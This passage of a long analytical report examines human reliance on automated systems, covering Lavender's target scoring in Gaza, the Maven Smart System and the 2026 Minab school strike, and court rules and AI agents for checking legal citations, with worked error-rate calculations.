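A change in the threshold could matter more. Suppose the staff drew their sample when the list contained 20,000 people, 90% of them militants, and officers then lowered the threshold and added 17,000 people, 60% of them militants. The longer list would contain 2,000 + 6,800 = 8,800 people wrongly marked as militants, an error rate of 24%. The original check would still be correct for the first 20,000 people, but not for the longer list.

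The result also depends on what the staff counted as correct. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the training data included civil defence workers, because the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. If the staff who checked the sample used the same definition, they would have marked such people as correct. If 27 of the 270 people marked correct were civil defence workers, only 243 of the 300 would be militants, and the error rate would be 19%, or about 7,000 people on the full list. The staff may also have judged the names from the same surveillance data that Lavender used, and so could have repeated its mistakes.

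The reported 90% is the share of people selected by Lavender who were affiliated with Hamas, not the share of all residents it would judge correctly. If 40,000 of Gaza's 2.3 million residents were militants, a system that judged 90% of militants and 90% of everyone else correctly would mark 36,000 militants and 226,000 other people. Only 14% of the people it marked would be militants, because non-militants far outnumber militants in the population.

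To produce a list of 37,000 that was 90% correct, the system would have to mark 33,300 of the 40,000 militants and only about one in 610 other residents. That percentage would also depend on how common militants were. If there were only 20,000 and the system's error rates stayed the same, it would mark 16,650 militants and about 3,730 other people, so 82% of its marks would be correct. A check from the second week of a war may therefore be out of date a month later, when many militants have died or moved. And since the staff sampled only people the system had marked, their check could not show how many militants it had missed.

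### What a 20-second review could detect

Checking whether a target's voice is male or female can catch a woman whom Lavender marked by mistake, but not a man. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or another man. The system also confused people with others who had the same name and nickname, and marked police officers and militants' relatives whose communication patterns resembled those of militants.

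If 370 of the 3,700 wrongly marked people were women, a perfect voice check would remove all of them and leave 3,330 wrongly marked men. The share of correct marks would rise only from 90% to 90.9%.

To catch the other errors, an analyst would need to find out who was using the phone now, whether two people had the same name, and what work the man did. Some of the answers might be in the raw intelligence, but the officers said they did not have to open it. The phone's location would not answer these questions either. Human Rights Watch argues that such data are not accurate enough to establish that a particular person is in a particular place.

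Reviewing 37,000 people would take about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, and 18,500 hours at half an hour each. The longer reviews would take 50 analysts about 46 days, working eight hours a day. One intelligence source told Abraham that it was not worth spending that kind of time on junior militants, and that the army had to accept some mistakes.

But half an hour is a small burden compared with the harm an error can do. If one in ten marked people was marked wrongly and a half-hour check catches half of these errors, analysts find one wrongly marked person for every 20 checks, or ten hours of work. Preventing that strike may also save the person's family. A lawyer who files a false citation risks a sanction, whereas almost all the harm from a wrong strike falls on people who have no say in how long the officer spends checking. The army could also have kept the longer check and attacked fewer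 people. Andersin (2025), in *The use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the law of targeting*, argues that commanders need enough time to verify targets that an algorithm proposes.

If analysts examined every target independently, as the IDF says, they could have caught many of these errors. Records of how long they spent on each target and how many names they rejected would help show whether they did. If a tenth of the names were wrong and analysts rejected almost none, their examinations missed most of the errors.

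### Why officers might trust a score

B. said he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. "The machine did it coldly," he told Abraham. Grief and anger can distort a soldier's judgement, but B. gave no error rate for people doing the same task. The system's scores also depended on earlier human decisions, such as whom to label a Hamas operative in the training data.

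A score, unlike a simple list, can indicate uncertainty. Once officers apply a threshold, however, they treat someone just above it the same as someone with the highest rating. They could have used the scores to decide whom to examine more carefully. But a rating of 80 means an 80% chance that someone is a militant only if the scores are calibrated.

Individual automation bias may explain less here than in the simulated drone missions, where participants were free to ignore the robot. Abraham's sources said that the army asked them to treat Lavender's marks essentially as orders, and that superiors shouted at them for more targets. An officer who doubted the system would still have been under pressure to follow it.

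The demand for targets also came from senior leaders, according to Ben Daniel's opinion essay in +972, *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026). Two days into the war, the chief of staff reportedly told Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000, and the chief of staff replied that the army did not have that many approved targets. By 10 November the army said it had attacked 15,000, more than twice as many as in the whole 2014 war. That total includes buildings and all other kinds of targets, so it does not show how many strikes began with a Lavender score.

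Ben Daniel argues that when officers approve targets in seconds, their signatures show very little about who is being killed or why. That is true of the review B. described, which established only that the target sounded like a man.

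## The Maven system and the strike on the Minab school

US forces used the Maven Smart System to plan strikes in the 2026 war with Iran. Maven mainly produces map points and ranked target lists, whereas Lavender reportedly scored people. Maven also includes a language model that writes prose. On 28 February, the first day of the war, American missiles hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. US records still listed the building as part of a naval base. Published accounts disagree about how much Maven contributed to the mistake, and the Pentagon has not released its investigation.

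### From sensor feeds to ranked targets

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon programme to train software to recognise objects in drone footage. Google was its first technology partner but pulled out in 2018 after protests, and the data-analysis company Palantir replaced it (Shabibi, 2026, *Maven's dawn*). Palantir's Maven Smart System combines drone, satellite and radar feeds with written reports.

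Maven's main functions are proposing targets, matching weapons to them and assessing the damage after a strike (Defense One, 2026). To propose a target, it cross-references open sources with classified ones, such as the databases of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). Before the war, it also gave exact coordinates and ranked the targets by importance, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). Officers can plan a strike in minutes instead of hours or days by clicking and dragging on a screen, which Albergotti compares to ordering a takeaway in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026).

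A correct detection can still lead to a wrongful attack. Shabibi describes a 2019 raid in Syria in which Maven's software detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Barakat, a survivor, said that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, the commander wrongly treated a correctly detected vehicle as a threat.

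According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and reported by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects with about 60% accuracy, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. These figures are too old to describe the current software, and they have little bearing on Minab, where the building was probably in US records long before anyone used Maven.

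The system's main effect is to increase the number of targets that forces can strike. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* says the system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, ten times what was possible before. Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that more than 100,000 personnel were using it by September 2026.

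### What the language model did

Anthropic's Claude was the language model in Maven at the start of the war. Reports conflict on whether it proposed targets or only helped people read. The Washington Post reports that Maven suggested and ranked targets, and that pairing it with Claude sped up the campaign, but doesn't say which of the two produced the suggestions. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* retells the claim and attributes the suggestions to Claude, apparently without new evidence. It says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

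Other accounts also describe a large role for Claude. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, used Claude for "target identification" among other tasks. In another article, The Decoder cites the Guardian's report that the system used automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike.

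Albergotti's sources say Claude has a smaller role, scanning and summarising relevant documents. Albergotti adds that language models are a long way from being able to make targeting decisions. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) states that humans selected all the targets. According to Amnesty International USA, Anthropic's chief executive said he didn't know whether or how the military had used the company's software to select targets.

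Some of this disagreement may be about words. Suppose an officer asks the model which sites in a province appear in reports about anti-ship missiles, and it returns 40 names. One person could call that a document search and another a target list. Whether people relied too much on the model's answers depends on what they did with them, and no public record shows the requests, the answers or any checks.

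The legal claim matters because a model given the false information that a building belongs to a naval base could write a clear, well-reasoned argument for the wrong conclusion that the building is a lawful target. A human lawyer could make the same mistake. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* points out that a legal review based on the DIA's old label would not have exposed the error. In either case, someone had to check the building itself, because reviewing the argument more carefully would not have helped.

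Claude's role in February may also be weak evidence of how Maven works today. The administration began replacing Claude after a dispute over Anthropic's limits on military use, and *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) reports that Maven now includes xAI's model Grok.

### How the school stayed on the target list

The school building once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images show that a barrier was put up between 2013 and 2016 to separate the building from the base, and that the building gained its own entrances. By 2017 it had an outdoor play area. The school also had a colourful website and had been online for years, according to Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

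The DIA's target database did not reflect any of this. Each of its thousands of entries has a number and an agency responsible for keeping it current. The agency responsible for Minab was probably either the DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff, a person familiar with the process told The Washington Post. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool that was not linked to the target database. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that the main database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its replacement is years behind schedule.

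Staff reviewed the building several times but never corrected the entry. US Senator Kaine (2026) complained to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". Repeated reviews add little if each reviewer starts from the same label and pictures, as with the allied report in the missile-brigade example.

The imagery was reportedly seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. But a satellite image from 2018 already showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings, so the age of the imagery can't be the whole explanation. A reviewer who had asked what the building was, instead of confirming that it still stood, might have recognized a school, although it is easier to see one when you already know it is there.

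Central Command had at least one more chance to catch the mistake. American targeting practice includes an optional step called target vetting, which checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether the review included vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting for first-day strikes would be unthinkable.

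CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) describes gaps in the target database that contributed to the mistake. It also reports that senior commanders bypassed warnings that the intelligence was severely out of date, and two sources said they did so for "expediency". If that is correct, commanders could have known that the records were old without an AI system.

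The number of targets made checking them harder, but not impossible. If an analyst took half an hour per target to look at a recent satellite image and search the web for what is at the coordinates, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or ten hours each for 50 analysts. Most of the first day's targets were probably fixed sites, and the United States chose when to attack, so it could have done this work before the war. There is much less time to check a mobile missile launcher that appears during a battle, so Central Command's failure to check a building that had stood in one place for years is harder to excuse.

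### The strike and the number of dead

The provincial governor said the strike came at about 10:45 a.m., while a father waiting outside for his sons placed it after 11:20. Accounts also differ on whether two or three missiles hit the school. According to Just Security, the principal moved pupils to a prayer room after the first impact and called their parents, and the second missile hit that room. If so, an officer watching the first impact might have been able to stop any later strike, unless the missiles were already on their way.

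The Pentagon has published no death toll, and other counts differ:

| Source | Total killed | Children killed |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, cited by CNN | 182 | 168 |
| Iranian state media, cited by The Washington Post | At least 175 | "Many" |
| Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) | At least 165 | "Many" |
| O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* | 156 | 120 |
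| Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* | More than 150 | At least 123 |

The highest figures come from Iranian state media, and the two lowest appeared in the autumn, after journalists had more time to check names.

### Human error or over-reliance on AI?

In March, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that humans were to blame, saying analysts had missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school, or failed to enter it in the database. Officials also told the New York Times that the strike was "human error in wartime" and unlikely to have resulted from new technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The legal scholar Crootof (2026) blames the Pentagon rather than AI, and recalls mistaken US strikes in Afghanistan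 in 2015 and 2021.

Bloomberg's September report on the unreleased Pentagon review gave a longer list of causes. According to Erfan's newsletter, which summarises the report, officials involved in the review cited outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and over-reliance on AI under time pressure. Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm specialist reviewed the Minab site. Erfan's headline says that the Pentagon blames AI, as does IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026). Both headlines are overstated, because AI was one of several causes and the Pentagon has not published any conclusion.

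Bloomberg reported that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not. That would make the failure an omission error, like those the students made in the flight simulator.

Suppose ten of 1,000 entries in a target list are wrong. If Maven can detect stale records and flags eight of the ten, two wrong entries remain unflagged. If it can't, all ten do. The Minab entry would look the same to an officer in both cases, so no one could rely on the missing flag without knowing what Maven checked for.

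Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. If the company is right about its role, the staff were relying on a check that did not exist. Palantir later added a function to Maven that re-reviews the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. The addition shows that such a check was feasible, but not that the company was at fault.

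The accounts from March and September are mostly compatible. Nobody seriously disputes that the false label came from people and old records, and over-reliance on AI could help explain why it remained in place until the missiles were launched. Just Security suggests that Maven may have "laundered" the old classification by giving it an appearance of analytical confidence. A map point can give that appearance without any prose. Its coordinates may be accurate to the metre even if the building there is a school, and an officer who sees only the point and its rank cannot tell how old the evidence is.

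The evidence for the AI part of the explanation is still thin. It comes from unnamed officials, who may prefer to blame software, just as Albergotti's sources may have wanted to protect it. Bloomberg's account of how the staff behaved deserves somewhat more weight than Albergotti's because it drew on people involved in the review, whereas Albergotti wrote less than three weeks after the strike.

Speed could also have contributed, even if Maven displayed every record correctly. Suppose older methods would have allowed only 100 of the first day's 1,000 strikes, and the school ranked no higher than an average target. The school would have had a one-in-ten chance of being hit that day, and staff would have had longer to notice the mistake before a later strike. They might still have missed it. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after reportedly relying on an outdated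 map.

### An investigation that commanders cannot learn from

A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been struck. CNN's sources say analysts finished the first two stages of a standard damage assessment within a week. Leaders did not order the third stage, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency would normally review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. A US official told CNN that a separate investigation replaced it. Investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April, but only a handful of officers could see what the investigators had learned from interviews, while commanders continued to order strikes.

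Democratic senators demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff not to expect publication before the 3 November elections, according to *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026). The findings were still unpublished on 26 November, O'Connor reports, and there was no news of a release by early December.

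The delay affects targeting as well as public accountability. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one checks the answer afterwards. An officer who doesn't know why the Minab entry passed review can't tell which other entries have the same defect. US forces had struck 13,000 targets by the end of the war's first month.

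### What the rules require of human judgement

The law of armed conflict requires people who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The United States has not joined the treaty that contains this wording, but Just Security says the rule also binds states by custom. What is feasible depends on the time and resources available. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. That argument is strong for a fixed building whose new use was visible in public images.

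Joint Publication 3-60, the US military's manual on targeting, requires current target data and a review of intelligence from all sources, according to Just Security. Officers may not simply accept a label they find in a database. But target vetting is optional, so a commander must make sure that the intelligence is sound but can apparently skip the formal procedure designed for that purpose.

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons. The 2023 version requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It covers missiles that can select their own targets, but not software that only proposes a target for a person to approve, because that software is not a weapon. It also sets no minimum time or evidence for that approval.

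Central Command could therefore have complied with the directive and still hit the school. Its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said in March that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. A human may have made the final decision at Minab, but a person who approves a target from a false record has not necessarily judged whether the building is military.

The US policy changes reported for 2026 mostly favour faster adoption of AI. Hegseth announced an "AI-first" strategy in January, according to O'Connor, and The Decoder reports that the Pentagon later unveiled an initiative on AI agents. Neither account describes a new minimum standard for reviewing targets proposed by software.

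### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

Supporters of military AI argue that it makes strikes more accurate and so protects civilians. Shabibi tested that claim for Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, using US strikes in Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017:

| | Before Maven | After Maven |
|---|---|---|
| US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
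| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which explains 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 came from a higher average toll per strike. The counts are minimums, and a few deadly strikes could account for much of the rise in that average.

The comparison can't show that Maven caused either increase. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia, so commanders there no longer needed near certainty that no civilian would be hurt. Looser rules would probably have produced more strikes and more deaths per strike even without new software. The war may also have changed. Militants may have spent more time among civilians, for example.

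A better test would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, in the same months and under the same rules, but the military has not released the records needed for this. The figures give no support to the claim that Maven reduced harm, and little to the claim that it increased harm.

### Could AI have found the school?

Albergotti argues that AI probably would not have made the mistake at Minab, because it can take in far more information than human-led systems, and a simple web search might have revealed the school. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts want software to check every target against public services such as Google Maps and send any discrepancy to a person.

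Checking only flagged targets could save analysts a lot of time. Suppose ten of 1,000 targets are civilian sites, and a cross-check flags eight of them along with 5% of the 990 genuine military targets. At half an hour each, analysts could examine the roughly 58 flagged targets in 29 hours, compared with 500 hours for the full list. But the two unflagged civilian sites would still be on the list, and officers who treated the missing flag as clearance would repeat the error reported at Central Command.

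The cross-check also has to use information from outside the target database. A tool that only re-read the database would have found a consistent record of a naval building at Minab. Public maps and recent images could have contradicted that record, as could the analyst's 2019 note if someone had connected the two systems. But some schools aren't on any map, and an enemy could falsely list a weapons depot as a school in public data, which is a reason to have a person investigate each flag instead of removing the target automatically.

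Nobody has published a test showing how often such a tool would work. Defense One says Maven already drew on open sources, yet it reportedly did not flag the school, which had its own website. Lewis offers one explanation, that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm and so don't get them. Software built to find as many targets as possible may have no check for evidence that a target should be rejected.

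The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, accepts in its position papers that AI decision-support systems could help protect civilians by gathering information faster, including public information about where civilians are. It recommends that people keep making the legal judgements, that militaries test the systems and limit what they use them for, and that users learn the systems' weaknesses and have enough time to question an output.

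Training and time seem the most relevant of these recommendations to Minab. Staff who knew that Maven did not check for stale records would have had a reason to check for them, and with more time they could have done so. Keeping a person in charge would have achieved little by itself. The simulated drone missions suggested that people tend to rely on a machine when their own evidence is poor, and an officer with only an old label and a map point has very little evidence of his own.

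## Court rules on checking and automatic citation checkers

Courts have written new rules on checking since *Mata*, and researchers have tested AI agents that check legal citations against court databases. The rules establish who is responsible for a false citation, and the software might help that person or the court find it. Both the rules and the software deal with prose. Nobody has published a test of software that checks military targets against outside sources.

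### What each rule requires

Lawyers were responsible for their filings long before AI. In US federal courts, a signature under Rule 11 of the civil procedure rules certifies that the signer has made a reasonable inquiry into the law. Newer rules restate that duty, extend it to managers or ask about AI directly:

| Rule | Required act | Who must do it | How a breach comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|
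| Federal Rule 11 | Make a reasonable inquiry before signing | Whoever signs, including people without lawyers | An opponent or judge looks up the citations |
| American Bar Association (ABA) Formal Opinion 512 (2024) | Check AI output as far as the tool and task require | Lawyers, with managers setting policy and supervising | Someone complains to the state regulator |
| *Ayinde* judgment, England and Wales (2025) | Check AI research against authoritative sources, and make sure colleagues do | Lawyers who use the research, and heads of chambers and firms | An opponent or judge finds a false citation, and the court may then question the leaders |
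| Individual US judges' disclosure orders | State whether AI helped with the filing, and sometimes where | Whoever files in that judge's court | Rarely, unless an error arouses suspicion |
| New York Part 161 (June 2026) | Review AI-assisted papers for invented material | Lawyers and parties who sign them | An opponent or judge looks up the citations |
| Florida Rule 2.515(d)(2) (June 2026) | Represent that cited authorities exist and are accurately cited | Everyone who signs a filing, with or without AI | An opponent or judge looks up the citations |

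The ABA's Opinion 512 comes closest to calibrated reliance. The ABA is a professional body whose opinions are advisory, though state regulators often follow them. Under the opinion, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts need not read them all if she has tested the tool on a smaller set and found its summaries accurate. The size of that smaller set matters. If she checks 20 summaries and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 14%, but if she checks 100 and finds none, it is unlikely to exceed 3%. The opinion is stricter for court filings, where lawyers must check citations and legal analysis before submission.

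In England, the High Court of Justice's judgment in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025) demands more of people who run legal practices. It dealt with two cases together. In one, a trainee barrister, Sarah Forey, had cited five nonexistent cases for a man seeking emergency housing, and the opposing council could not find them. In the other, a solicitor had relied on legal research by his own client, who had used AI. A court assistant checked 45 citations and found that 18 of the cases did not exist, including one attributed to the judge who was reading the citation.

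The court held that lawyers must check AI research against sources such as the National Archives' free database of judgments, even when someone else did the research. It also told heads of chambers (the groups in which barristers practise) and managing partners to take "practical and effective measures" to ensure their colleagues comply. At future hearings of this kind, judges will ask whether those leaders have done so. The court thought more guidance would not be enough, because the profession already had plenty.

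This puts pressure on the people who can change how a practice works. The head of the law centre that instructed Forey, for example, now requires his staff to check every citation a barrister supplies. But the court did not list the measures it expects, and it will ask about them only after someone has found a false citation. Sullivan & Cromwell could have pointed to its compulsory training and its manual, but its filing still contained errors.

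### Disclosure or certification

Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* (2025) describes court orders that require lawyers to disclose AI use in a filing, certify that someone independently reviewed the text, or confirm that the filing complies with Rule 11. Many judges also want lawyers to name the program and identify the passages it wrote, according to the National Law Review's *Citation Not Found*.

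In *Lacey*, lawyers turned an AI-assisted outline into a brief without knowing where the outline came from. A disclosure order might have helped by making them ask. But such an order works only if people know, and admit, that they used AI. Forey denied using it, then said she might have read AI summaries in search results without realising what they were. The court never established where her fake cases came from. Disclosure will also become less useful to judges as AI use spreads, because if nine filings in ten carry the same statement, it doesn't help a judge decide which ones to check.

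New York does not require lawyers to disclose AI use. Under Part 161, they may use AI but must make sure their papers contain no "fabricated or fictitious cases, statutes, or other material" (New York State Unified Court System, 2026). By signing a paper, a lawyer certifies that it has been checked for such material, according to the wording quoted in Pospis Law's *New York Courts’ New Rule Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2026). A lawyer who doesn't know that a colleague used AI may not realise that the rule applies to her.

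Florida's rule avoids that problem because it doesn't mention AI. On 28 May 2026 the Supreme Court of Florida (2026) amended Rule 2.515(d)(2) (docket SC2026-0673). Anyone who signs a filing now represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". The rule took effect on 15 June. It lists possible sanctions, from a reprimand to dismissal of the case, and gives the signer a right to be heard before any are imposed. The court also barred local courts from imposing their own AI disclosure and certification requirements, which had come to vary from place to place.

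Neither New York's rule nor Florida's clearly covers a brief that misdescribes a real case. The case itself is not "fabricated or fictitious", although in New York a false description of it might count as fabricated "other material". In Florida, the court did not define "accurately cited", which could mean that the name, volume and page are right or that the case supports the lawyer's point. Judges can still punish misdescriptions under older rules, but a lawyer who treats the new rules as a checklist may stop checking once she has confirmed that her cases exist.

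### Does certification add anything?

The lawyer and columnist Nicole Black argues in *Florida joins New York, adopting its own AI rule* (2026) that these rules are redundant. She says that reading a filing and making sure it is accurate is "lawyering 101", and that false citations show incompetence, which courts can already punish. New York's own advisory committee agreed that its proposal created no new duty, according to Mondaq's *The More Things Change, the More They Stay the Same*. In England, a working group of the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure, reached a similar provisional view about written arguments, as Stephenson Harwood reports. The Council's *The Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026) still asked lawyers whether they would prefer a specific declaration of AI use.

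Some of the evidence supports Black. Peter LoDuca signed the *Mata* filing under penalty of perjury without looking at any of the cases it cited. In Skitka's flight simulations, telling students that they must verify each recommendation did not reduce their errors. Lawyers will probably come to sign a new certification as routinely as they sign the existing ones.

Florida's rule arguably changes more than it seems to. Signers already had to represent that there were good grounds for a filing, but only "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief". The new promise about citations has no such qualification. A lawyer who cites an invented case therefore breaks it even if she honestly believed the case was real, though she could say that she had kept the old promise. Judges can still consider her honesty when choosing a sanction.

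The rule also gives people without lawyers, who file most of the false citations that US courts report, a plain statement of what they must check. The Florida court adopted it mainly because one statewide rule is easier to follow than a different order in each courthouse.

Black would rather keep educating lawyers and penalising the negligent ones. But penalties seem to follow less often than they used to. Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, gives figures from Charlotin's database for US cases:

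| | 2025 | 2026, to 27 July |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded cases | 524 | 668 |
| Cases with a fine or other monetary sanction | 97 (19%) | 58 (9%) |
| Referrals to disciplinary authorities | 59 (11%) | 21 (3%) |

The share of cases that led to a monetary sanction halved, although Langham describes an ongoing crackdown. People without lawyers made up about 60% of the cases in both years, so a change in who was caught doesn't explain the fall. Some of the 2026 cases may still lead to penalties.

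Black is therefore mostly right about the duty, but Florida's rule is still a modest improvement because it makes a breach easier to prove once someone has found the false citation. Software could help people find false citations, which the rule doesn't do.

### Five kinds of citation error

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Princeton researchers Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested how well AI can do that job. They built a dataset, LePhantomCite, from 1,300 short texts. They took 1,000 excerpts from appeal briefs that lawyers had filed between 2012 and 2021, before chatbots were in wide use, and planted errors in half of them. The other 300 texts were statements by language models about what a case had decided, and only 42 of those were correct. The dataset has 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 contain an error.

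The AI agent in the main test was OpenAI's GPT-5 with search tools. It listed the citations, quotations and legal claims in an excerpt and marked each as correct, false or pending. It then chose its next step, such as looking up a citation in CourtListener (a free database of US court decisions), searching the web or reading part of a decision. It updated the list after each step and had to stop after 30.

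An earlier summary by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, gives slightly different results from the paper:

| Error | Share of all errors | Caught, earlier summary | Caught, paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| The volume and page belong to a different case | 17% | 97.1% | 100% |
| The page reference within the case is wrong | 16% | 18.2% | 52.8% |
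| The quotation is not word for word | 15% | 82.6% | 95.2% |
| The case does not support the claim | 38% | 84.0% | 83.2% |
| All errors | 100% | 82.8% | 84.4% |

The biggest disagreement is over page references, where the paper's figure has a margin of error of 16 points. Without search tools, GPT-5 caught only 58.2% of all errors. The agent also found more than ten mistakes that the original lawyers had made, such as citing volume 216 instead of volume 276.

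The perfect score on nonexistent cases came from an easy test, because the researchers cited made-up series of law reports. A chatbot usually invents a case in a real series, as ChatGPT did when it gave *Varghese* another case's volume and page. That error is closer to the second kind in the table, which the agent also caught almost every time.

Errors of the fifth kind vary more in real filings than in this test. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) describes a newer dataset of 3,396 claims about court decisions. For a quarter of them, the decision neither supports nor contradicts the claim. Some of these claims add a plausible detail that the decision never mentions, such as the length of a prison sentence. To catch such a claim, a checker has to establish that the detail appears nowhere in the decision, so finding one relevant passage is not enough.

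Even careful lawyers misdescribe cases. The judge in *Mata* imposed a single $5,000 penalty jointly on two lawyers and their firm, but according to an appendix to the *Ayinde* judgment, he fined them $5,000 each.

### What a checker leaves in a brief

Liu and colleagues also measured how often chatbots invent citations. They gave 92 drafting requests to eight models that had each been the free default in ChatGPT, and checked more than 8,000 citations. The error rate fell from around 25% for early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. Later models are considerably stronger, but no results for them on the same test seem to have been published, so the rate for a chatbot today may be lower than 6.57%.

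Suppose a brief has 30 citations from a model with that error rate, and a checker catches 82.8% of errors. On average,

errors before checking = 30 × 0.0657 = 1.97

errors after checking = 1.97 × (1 − 0.828) = 0.34.

If the errors are independent, about 29% of such briefs would still contain at least one.

That calculation combines two figures that measure different things. The 6.57% counts only nonexistent cases and mismatched names, which the checker almost always catches. Even at the 97.1% catch rate in the earlier summary, only about 0.06 of the 1.97 errors would remain. The model would probably also misdescribe some real cases, which the 6.57% leaves out. If it misdescribed two, the checker would miss 16% of them, or 0.32. More than four-fifths of the remaining errors would then be real cases that don't support the brief.

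The test results show the same pattern. At the paper's rates, out of 1,000 errors in the same proportions as the dataset, the agent would miss about 75 wrong page references, 63 misrepresented cases, seven misquotations and no invented cases. A misrepresented case can change a ruling, while a wrong page number usually wastes a few minutes of a reader's time.

### False alarms

A checker can also flag citations that are correct. Recall is the share of real errors that a checker catches, and precision is the share of its flags that point to real errors. The GPT-5 agent's recall was 84.4%, but its precision was only 40.8%, so most of its flags were false. Liu and colleagues also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the model Opus 4.8. Its precision was higher, at 76.1%, but its recall was only 62.8%.

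Precision would be lower in practice. About a quarter of the citations in the dataset contain errors, and real briefs usually have a much smaller share. The published figures imply roughly 0.4 false flags per correct citation for the GPT-5 agent and 0.06 for Claude Code. Applied to the brief with 30 citations and two errors, they give:

| | GPT-5 agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Real errors flagged | 1.7 | 1.3 |
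| False flags | 11 | 2 |
| Errors missed | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Time to examine the flags, at ten minutes each | About 2 hours | About half an hour |

These estimates are rough, partly because a checker can raise several flags about one citation, but they suggest that the less precise checker could be better value. If a lawyer's time costs $300 an hour, examining the extra flags costs about $500. If an uncaught error costs $10,000, as in the earlier examples, catching another 0.4 errors saves about $4,000. But she gets that benefit only if she examines every flag, and after ten false alarms in a row she may well dismiss the next flag without looking.

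Liu and colleagues suggest that courts could screen filings automatically, at or before submission. This would address a weakness of all the rules, which is that a breach stays hidden until an opponent or judge looks up the faulty citation. But at Claude Code's false-alarm rate, about 86% of briefs with 30 correct citations would receive at least one flag. A court could not treat a flag as evidence of a breach, and staff would have to examine each one. It would be more practical to begin by checking only whether the cited cases exist, which takes a simple look-up in a sufficiently complete database.

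The agents would also need to handle longer documents. The test excerpts had a median of two citations, but one brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000. In a sample of the GPT-5 agent's misses, 37% occurred because the agent ran out of steps, sometimes after repeating a failed search.

### Why paywalls limit any checker

American court decisions are in the public domain, but no free service has all of them. The federal courts' own system charges by the page, and commercial databases can charge up to $100 for a search. When Liu and colleagues looked up the 27,949 different citations in their briefs, CourtListener had no match for about 10%. Most of the unmatched citations used numbers that Westlaw or Lexis had assigned.

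A failed search in an incomplete database is weak evidence that a case is invented. Suppose a brief cites 28 real cases and two invented ones. A free database that lacks 10% of real cases will, on average, be missing 2.8 of the real ones as well as both fakes. The chance that a case not found in the database is invented is therefore 2 ÷ 4.8, or about 42%.

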